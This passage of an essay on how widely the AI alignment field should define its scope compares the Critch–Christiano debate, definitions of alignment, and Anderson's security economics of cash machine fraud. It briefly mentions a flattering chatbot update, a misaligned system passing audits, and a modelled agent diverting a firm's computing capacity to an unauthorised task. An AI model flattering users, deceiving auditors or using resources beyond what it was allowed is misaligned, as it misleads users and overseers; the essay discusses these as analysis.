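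Computational social choice is harder to judge. Critch expected it to grow as companies came under pressure over decisions that affect all of society. That pressure has come, but lawmakers and judges have so far responded with bans, audits and time limits. Companies can comply with these without any method for combining people's preferences. Unless that changes, a neglect score of 4 in 2030 may be too low.

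On accountability, Critch compared technology companies with pharmaceutical companies. A pharmaceutical company that wants to make viruses must get authorisation, follow standard safety procedures and accept outside audits. In 2020, almost no public rules governed what a technology company built in private. California has since ordered audits of companion chatbots, so demand for accountability has grown, but researchers still lack some of the methods. Reuel and colleagues listed verifiable audits as an open problem in 2024. Critch's forecast of 5 looks reasonable. Of the four areas, accountability has the most to do with principals.

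### Critch, Christiano and Shah on careers

In the discussion beneath his March 2021 story about the production web, Critch argued that one more careful thinker would reduce risk most by studying how AI-enhanced companies and countries could bargain with and govern each other. Technology companies already have strong reasons to make their systems do what the companies want. Critch said he would change his mind if trillion-dollar companies stopped trying to do this.

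Christiano gave several reasons to keep recruiting for alignment:

- Few people were working on it in 2021, so a handful of newcomers would make a large proportional difference.
- If companies later invest heavily, people who trained early will be especially valuable, because it is hard to expand a field very quickly.
- AI might advance too fast for companies to solve the problem at the last minute.
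- Customers may be fairly happy with a misaligned system that appears to do a good job and passes every audit, so the market may not demand enough safety.

Some of these reasons hold up better today than others. In 2018 Wei Dai counted about 20 full-time researchers working mostly on AI systems' motivation. McAleese's figure of 600 technical staff covers a wider range of work, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a handful of newcomers now makes a much smaller difference. The worry about speed has grown stronger since then. GPT-4o gives some support to Christiano's point about customers, because its flattering version did well when OpenAI tested it on a small number of users.

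Critch then specified that his advice was for a new person with talents similar to Christiano's, or someone about to take a job making AI more capable. He did not want Christiano to quit, and he did not endorse moving established alignment researchers to problems with many stakeholders unless they were naturally interested. This is consistent with comparative advantage, because in the simple example an established researcher would give up 10 units of alignment work, while someone who was going to work on capabilities would give up none.

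They also disagreed about which work on cooperation would help. Christiano thought coordination between AI systems would be much like coordination between people. He expected more from studying and improving the institutions people already have than from computational social choice or from training several AI systems to interact. Critch agreed that existing institutions matter but thought Christiano undervalued technical ideas such as the blockchain, which lets people make contracts that software carries out automatically. If Christiano is right about this, the best newcomer for many-stakeholder problems may be a political scientist or an experienced negotiator, and a machine learning researcher would do better to stay with alignment.

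Critch predicted that researchers worried about extinction would keep neglecting these problems for at least three to five years. The five years ended in spring 2026, and 80,000 Hours counts only tens of people working on related problems, which suggests he was right.

Rohin Shah, who reviewed Critch's story and Christiano's alternative that spring, thought the choice mattered less than either of them did. He guessed that the difference between the two topics was minor compared with how much more a given person was interested in one of them. He still thought that, other things being equal, technical researchers would do slightly more good by working on intent alignment.

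Shah's view holds for some inputs to the model and not others. If being interested in a subject makes someone three times as productive, that outweighs a 1.2-fold advantage from joining the less crowded field, but not a 20-fold one. Agreeing with Shah therefore requires believing that the two fields are closer in value than the smallest headcounts imply, perhaps because economists and lawyers should be partly included in the count or because returns diminish slowly. Both are plausible. But interest can be a poor guide, since people tend to be interested in what their friends study and what employers pay for.

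### Researchers whose employer is the principal

Many alignment researchers work for the companies whose incentives are in question. This gives them access to models and a chance to fix problems before launch. But a researcher who concludes that the company is being short-sighted has to tell the people who pay their salary.

Suppose a company dismisses a safety researcher who told an outside evaluator about a harmful feature. The company says the researcher broke its confidentiality rules, and the researcher says the company wanted to hide the problem. Outsiders may have no way to tell who is right, because the company wrote the rules, investigated the breach and chose the penalty. Every company needs some confidentiality rules, because researchers handle trade secrets and dangerous information. But these rules make it hard for employees to tell the public that their employer wants the wrong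 thing.

One possible response is for a company to embed outside assessors among its staff and let them publish what they find, except for trade secrets and dangerous details.

Access and freedom to publish both affect how much a researcher adds. Suppose an employee has an 80 per cent chance of finding evidence that a company is knowingly keeping a harmful feature, but only a 30 per cent chance of being able to publish it. The public then learns about it 24 per cent of the time. An outsider with a 20 per cent chance of finding the evidence and a 90 per cent chance of publishing it does slightly worse, at 18 per cent. An embedded assessor with a 60 per cent chance of finding it and a 70 per cent chance of publishing it does much better, at 42 per cent.

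Publication matters less if the company wants to fix the problem. An employee who had built a test for flattery before the GPT-4o update could have prevented the harm without telling anyone outside OpenAI. Publication matters a great deal in a case like Meta's, where a jury found that the company already knew about the harm. So the case for working inside a company is stronger when a failure would embarrass the company than when the company profits from it.

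Embedded assessors would only partly fill that gap. If a company let them examine only how its models behave, they could discover that a chatbot flatters people, but not that managers launched it over testers' objections. A company that invites assessors in can ask them to leave, unless a law such as California's requires the audit. Someone who wants to study a company's motives will therefore usually have more freedom at a university or a regulator, but much less evidence to examine.

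## What a field loses by widening or narrowing its scope

Researchers choose projects partly by what their field counts as its job. If alignment researchers include short-sighted principals, they risk *scope creep*, the gradual widening of a field's task until the field loses its focus, its expertise or a testable goal. If they leave such principals out, failures like the one in the manager's bonus example may end up being no field's job. People have often debated this choice by arguing over what "alignment" means.

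### How "alignment" came to have several meanings

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described two principal-agent problems in building advanced AI. The first is between a project's sponsors and the developers they hire, and Bostrom expected standard management techniques to apply to it. The second is between the developers and the AI system they build, and it needs new techniques. A manager who takes a bonus at the owners' expense resembles a developer who works against a sponsor, so that kind of failure belongs to the first problem, which Bostrom had already separated from the behaviour of AI.

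At about the same time, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the computer scientist Stuart Russell introduced the term "AI alignment". MIRI had previously used "Friendly AI", which suggested that the problem was only to give an AI good values. A 2014 MIRI paper called a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". Arbital, a website that explained MIRI's ideas, used the word much more broadly. It defined alignment as the study of how to develop advanced AI "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world", and even included forecasts of how quickly an AI might gain new abilities.

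Christiano used the term "AI control" until 2017, when Rob Bensinger of MIRI suggested "alignment" in an email discussion and linked it to the problem Bostrom described between developers and their AI. Christiano took "alignment" to mean that an AI tries to do what its principal wants, though he later thought he had misunderstood Bensinger. His definition excluded *boxing*, which means confining an AI so that it can do little damage even if its aims are bad.

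Wei Dai argued that MIRI's broad usage came first and should have priority. Christiano replied that nearly all the work people called alignment, including MIRI's own, fitted the narrow definition. The sentence in MIRI's 2014 paper gives some support to Christiano because it is close to his meaning, while Arbital's broader definition gives some support to Dai.

Bensinger later wrote that he had "basically given up on trying to achieve uniformity". He now asks people to say whether they mean intent alignment or *outcome alignment*, the broad sense, which concerns the AI's actual results. He still defends the broad term because he wants researchers to focus on the results they are after, and he thinks a precise technical concept is at best a loose proxy for those results. Another participant found it odd that an AI could then count as aligned even if it wanted to kill everyone, as long as its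 developers had made sure it couldn't get away with it. Bensinger replied that many political alliances work this way.

### What widening would cost

Christiano objects that the outcome definition excludes almost nothing. Most people who work on AI, including those who study AI ethics and those who make systems more capable, believe they are helping it produce good outcomes. If all of them are doing alignment research, it is hard to say what result would show that alignment research was failing.

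In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann describes how misalignment can become a catch-all explanation for failures. Nobody can observe an intention directly, and "intention" could mean an explicit instruction, a broader goal or an outcome the user would have approved of. Unless somebody specifies the relevant intention in advance, people can call almost any harm "unintended" afterwards and blame misalignment, and no evidence can count against that explanation.

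Großmann imagines an AI system that in 2000 invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. By the standards of the time, the system would have done what its developers wanted. If Transformers caused severe harm decades later, the system would count as misaligned in retrospect under a definition of alignment based on outcomes, although nothing about it had changed. Courts avoid this problem in negligence cases by judging an action on what people could have known beforehand, and Großmann wants researchers to set their targets beforehand too.

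OpenAI's flattering update meets that standard, because the company had written a rule against flattery before it launched the model. A company with no such rule could also call the flattery unintended, and nobody could check whether it was. Saying "the model was misaligned" would even protect the company's managers, since it sounds much less like their fault than "we trained it on approval ratings".

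A broad goal can also meet Großmann's standard. Before launch, a company could predict that teenagers who use its chatbot for six months will sleep as long as teenagers who don't. But the result would depend on the model, the company's decisions and the users' habits, so if the teenagers slept less, researchers would still have to find out which of these to change.

A field that widens its scope may also lack the expertise to judge the new work. Reviewers who understand neural networks can spot a flawed training experiment but may not notice that a proposed bonus contract repeats a scheme that failed at banks years ago.

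Widening the field's scope would also require technical staff to make more political choices, though even narrow work involves some. Großmann cites a 2016 method by Bolukbasi and colleagues for removing bias from word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. The method removed the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female", so the researchers had to judge which associations were harmful stereotypes. Few people would object to that judgement. But researchers who set out to correct a company's priorities would have to decide how much profit it should give up to protect a teenager's sleep, without the mandate that legislators have. Methods for combining many people's preferences don't remove the problem, because somebody has to choose the method.

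Broad terms can also bring together people who want different things. In 2024, Critch warned of "conflationary alliances", which grow by persuading people to treat several things they value as one. His examples of terms blurred in this way were "technical safety", "alignment", "security" and "existential safety". One reader agreed and complained that junior researchers use "AI safety" and "AI alignment" interchangeably, although either can exist without the other. The name of the main forum for AI safety, the Alignment Forum, adds to the confusion. A blurred term may make it easier to recruit people and raise money, but the members still disagree when they have to divide the budget. Someone who joined to stop addictive chatbots and someone who joined to stop an AI takeover may each feel misled when money goes to the other's cause.

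### What narrowing would cost

People outside the field may hear "aligned" as "safe". Großmann quotes a 2026 statement in which MIRI calls for the world to stop developing AI "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". Readers could take this to mean very different policies, depending on how they define alignment. Under Arbital's definition, development can resume once advanced AI would turn out well, but under Christiano's it could resume once AI systems try to do what their principals want, even if those principals are two firms in a race. Großmann also fears that waiting for a solution that may never come will delay measures society already needs.

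Companies often have little reason to take up the problems that alignment researchers leave out. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), private companies have weaker incentives to invest in safety when a harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. For example, when somebody uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the price of developing the product does not include the harm to the victim. Google DeepMind's safety plan leaves structural risks to new norms and institutions, but the people with the authority to create them may lack the technical knowledge.

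Dai gave another reason to work on such problems early. If a problem is very hard, somebody needs to produce persuasive evidence of this while there is still time to delay advanced AI. A problem may look easy only because nobody has studied it.

### A narrow definition with a wide sense of responsibility

Several people in this debate want to define alignment narrowly without ignoring the problems outside that definition. Christiano thought those problems should be described better and worked on separately, whatever they were called. Critch recommends work that he would not call alignment research. Großmann values alignment research as one form of risk control, and wants the people who deploy AI agents to remain identifiable and accountable for the agents' effects.

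Dai defended the broad definition by arguing that AI researchers are responsible for the problems it covers or could help solve them. A researcher could agree with Dai about what needs doing and still use Christiano's vocabulary.

People easily neglect a responsibility that is nobody's job. A researcher may conclude that some companies will use a new training method to make chatbots more addictive, and then have nobody to pass the problem to. Computer security had a similar gap at the start of this century, and a small group of researchers filled it by starting a new field.

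### Who paid for cash machine fraud

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that perverse incentives were at least as much to blame for insecurity as weak technical measures. He expected trouble wherever the party able to protect a system was not the one that would suffer if protection failed. A common view at the time was that computer security came down to technical measures, such as better cryptography and firewalls.

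His first example was the cash machine. If an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

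Suppose a security measure costs a bank £1 million and prevents £3 million of fraud. If the bank bears all the losses from fraud, it gains £2 million by adopting the measure. If it can push nine-tenths of those losses onto its customers, it saves only £300,000, so it is better off doing nothing. Improving the measure will change that decision only if it becomes much cheaper or more effective.

*Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993) had already described how British banks told customers who complained that they were lying, mistaken or the victims of friends or relatives. In Hastings, a bank clerk issued an extra card for a housewife's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200 each. The bank did not believe the housewife, and discovered the thief only when he confessed. In 1985, a court convicted a teenage girl of stealing £40 from her father after her lawyers told her she had no defence.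 It later turned out that there had been no theft, only a clerical error by the bank.

The banks' denials also stopped them from learning. They argued that a computer fault would cause disputed withdrawals all over the country, so withdrawals near a customer's home had to be the customer's fault. But dishonest bank staff also tended to use machines in the victim's neighbourhood. At one bank, a manager tried to cut costs by abolishing the rule that two employees had to control unissued cards and PINs together. The bank did not reduce staff, however, and its losses rose tenfold. Managers in the affected departments did not want to risk their careers by complaining.

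Anderson found that implementation errors and management failures caused most of the frauds he studied. Security researchers had missed much of this because they tended to find such blunders uninteresting and concentrated on subtler technical attacks. This narrow focus left even the field's technical experts with a wrong picture of how their systems failed.

Some customers made false claims under the American rule, but Anderson estimated that these cost the average bank only about $15,000 a year. The comparison between countries is less conclusive than it looks, because their banking systems may have differed in other ways and Anderson was advising customers who were suing British banks. He also reported that Italy had the worst card forgery, which he blamed on fake cash machines and real ones that were not connected to the banks' computers. So technology still mattered, even if incentives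 explained why banks were slow to fix it.

### What security economics achieved

Anderson presented his 2001 paper to about 17 people at a security conference. Anderson (2012) recounts in *Security Economics* that he and the economist Hal Varian organised a workshop on the subject the following June, and that it later grew to more than 100 participants.

One use of the new field was finding out which defences were worth paying for. In 2010, a network of hijacked computers called Rustock sent about a third of the world's spam. It earned its operators about $3.5 million, while fighting spam cost the world about $1 billion. A third of that cost is roughly a hundred times what the operators earned. Anderson and his colleagues concluded that governments should spend more on arresting the few gangs responsible. But the police got only £20 million of the extra £650 million that Britain allocated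 to cyber-security for 2011 to 2015.

*Security Economics* (Moore, 2024), a guide to the field, describes data breach laws as a success. California passed the first in 2002, requiring companies to disclose breaches that exposed residents' personal information. Deirdre Mulligan, who proposed the clause, took the idea from a US register of toxic pollution. The register imposed no fines, but pollution fell once companies had to report it. Before the disclosure laws, many companies did not take data breaches seriously, but now their boards do. Security economists can't take credit for California's law, but in 2008 they recommended a similar one for Europe, and the European Commission adopted the proposal.

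Other results are weaker. Moore reports that software companies have mostly avoided liability for insecure products, and that researchers still don't know how far spending on security reduces financial losses. Certification has also gone wrong. The US government once tested the products it intended to rely on, but under a later international scheme, vendors pay for the tests and can look for the most lenient tester. Researchers later used a paper clip to read customers' PINs from a card terminal that had passed an evaluation under this scheme. An AI company that chose and paid its own auditor could also look for the most lenient one.

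There is no sign that technical security work suffered. Anderson spent early 2002 at MIT working mostly on technical topics, which led to two large collaborations. Research on economic questions also produced useful technical evidence. Andy Ozment, one of Anderson's students, collected bug reports and found that software became more secure with age, which supported responsible disclosure of flaws so that vendors would fix them.

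One researcher's schedule is weak evidence about a whole profession, and nobody knows what the new field's members would otherwise have discovered. Still, the way the field was organised probably limited the loss. Security economists had their own name and workshop, so cryptographers didn't have to redefine cryptography to include bank liability. When psychology attracted more interest, the organisers gave it a separate workshop, partly because the existing conferences had plenty of papers on their core topics. More technical work might not have helped much where companies weren't using the technology they already had. Moore notes that programming languages designed to prevent a common class of memory errors have existed for decades, but developers still write commercial software in C and attackers still exploit those errors.

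### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Some AI companies are in much the same position as the British banks. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. But the supplier may spend too little, because its safety work benefits every agency and its fees capture only part of the gain.

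A minimum safety standard increases investment in the model, although a very strict one could drive the supplier out of the market. Making the supplier liable has similar results to leaving the agencies liable, so shifting liability might achieve less here than it did for cash machines. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks, which matters because Moore recommends liability where cleanup costs are manageable and rules set in advance where a failure would be catastrophic, as with nuclear accidents.

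Banks could improve security with methods that already existed, such as cryptography and video cameras. AI companies can likewise test for flattery today, so better incentives might be enough to make them do it. But no incentive can make a company adopt a reliable method for aligning very powerful systems before someone invents it. Liability could persuade the company to wait or to pay for research, but alignment researchers would still have to do the work. Security economics is therefore a better precedent for harms that companies know how to prevent than for those they don't.

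An AI agent might have goals of its own, unlike the cash machines at Anderson's banks, so a regulator would have to consider the AI's incentives as well as the company's. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an agent that diverts some of a firm's computing capacity to an unauthorised task. As useful AI services become scarcer, each additional unit adds more to the firm's profit. An agent that also values the firm's business, perhaps because revenue pays for its computing, then has less reason to divert more. But if the diversion also harms other firms, investors may not account for all of the harm.

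Liability can also make failures harder to study. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, warns that companies and insurers may turn to lawyers instead of safety engineers and bury findings that could prove negligence. There is evidence of this in cyber insurance, and according to the paper, there is no reason why AI would be different. Burying findings would be especially damaging in cases like the firm's loss of 30, where the cause can't be determined from the accounts alone. The paper recommends mandatory disclosure and a government database to which companies could report incidents anonymously.

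Even a good assignment of liability can go out of date. In Britain, losses from scams that trick people into making a payment themselves rose 22 per cent to £316 million in the first half of 2026, while losses from unauthorised payments fell 2 per cent (Business Quarter, *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m*, 2026). Two-thirds of these scams begin on technology platforms (Computer Weekly, *UK Finance ‘shocked but not surprised’ by rise in fraud*, 2026). UK Finance, which represents the banks, wants stronger duties for technology and telecommunications companies. The banks have an obvious interest in sharing the cost, but Anderson's principle supports them if platforms can stop the scams more cheaply than banks can.

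There may be less time for such adjustments with AI. Anderson surveyed cash machine fraud in 1993, and 19 years later he reported that a draft European regulation included a breach disclosure rule. At that pace, a field that began studying the incentives of AI companies today would not see a comparable draft until 2045.
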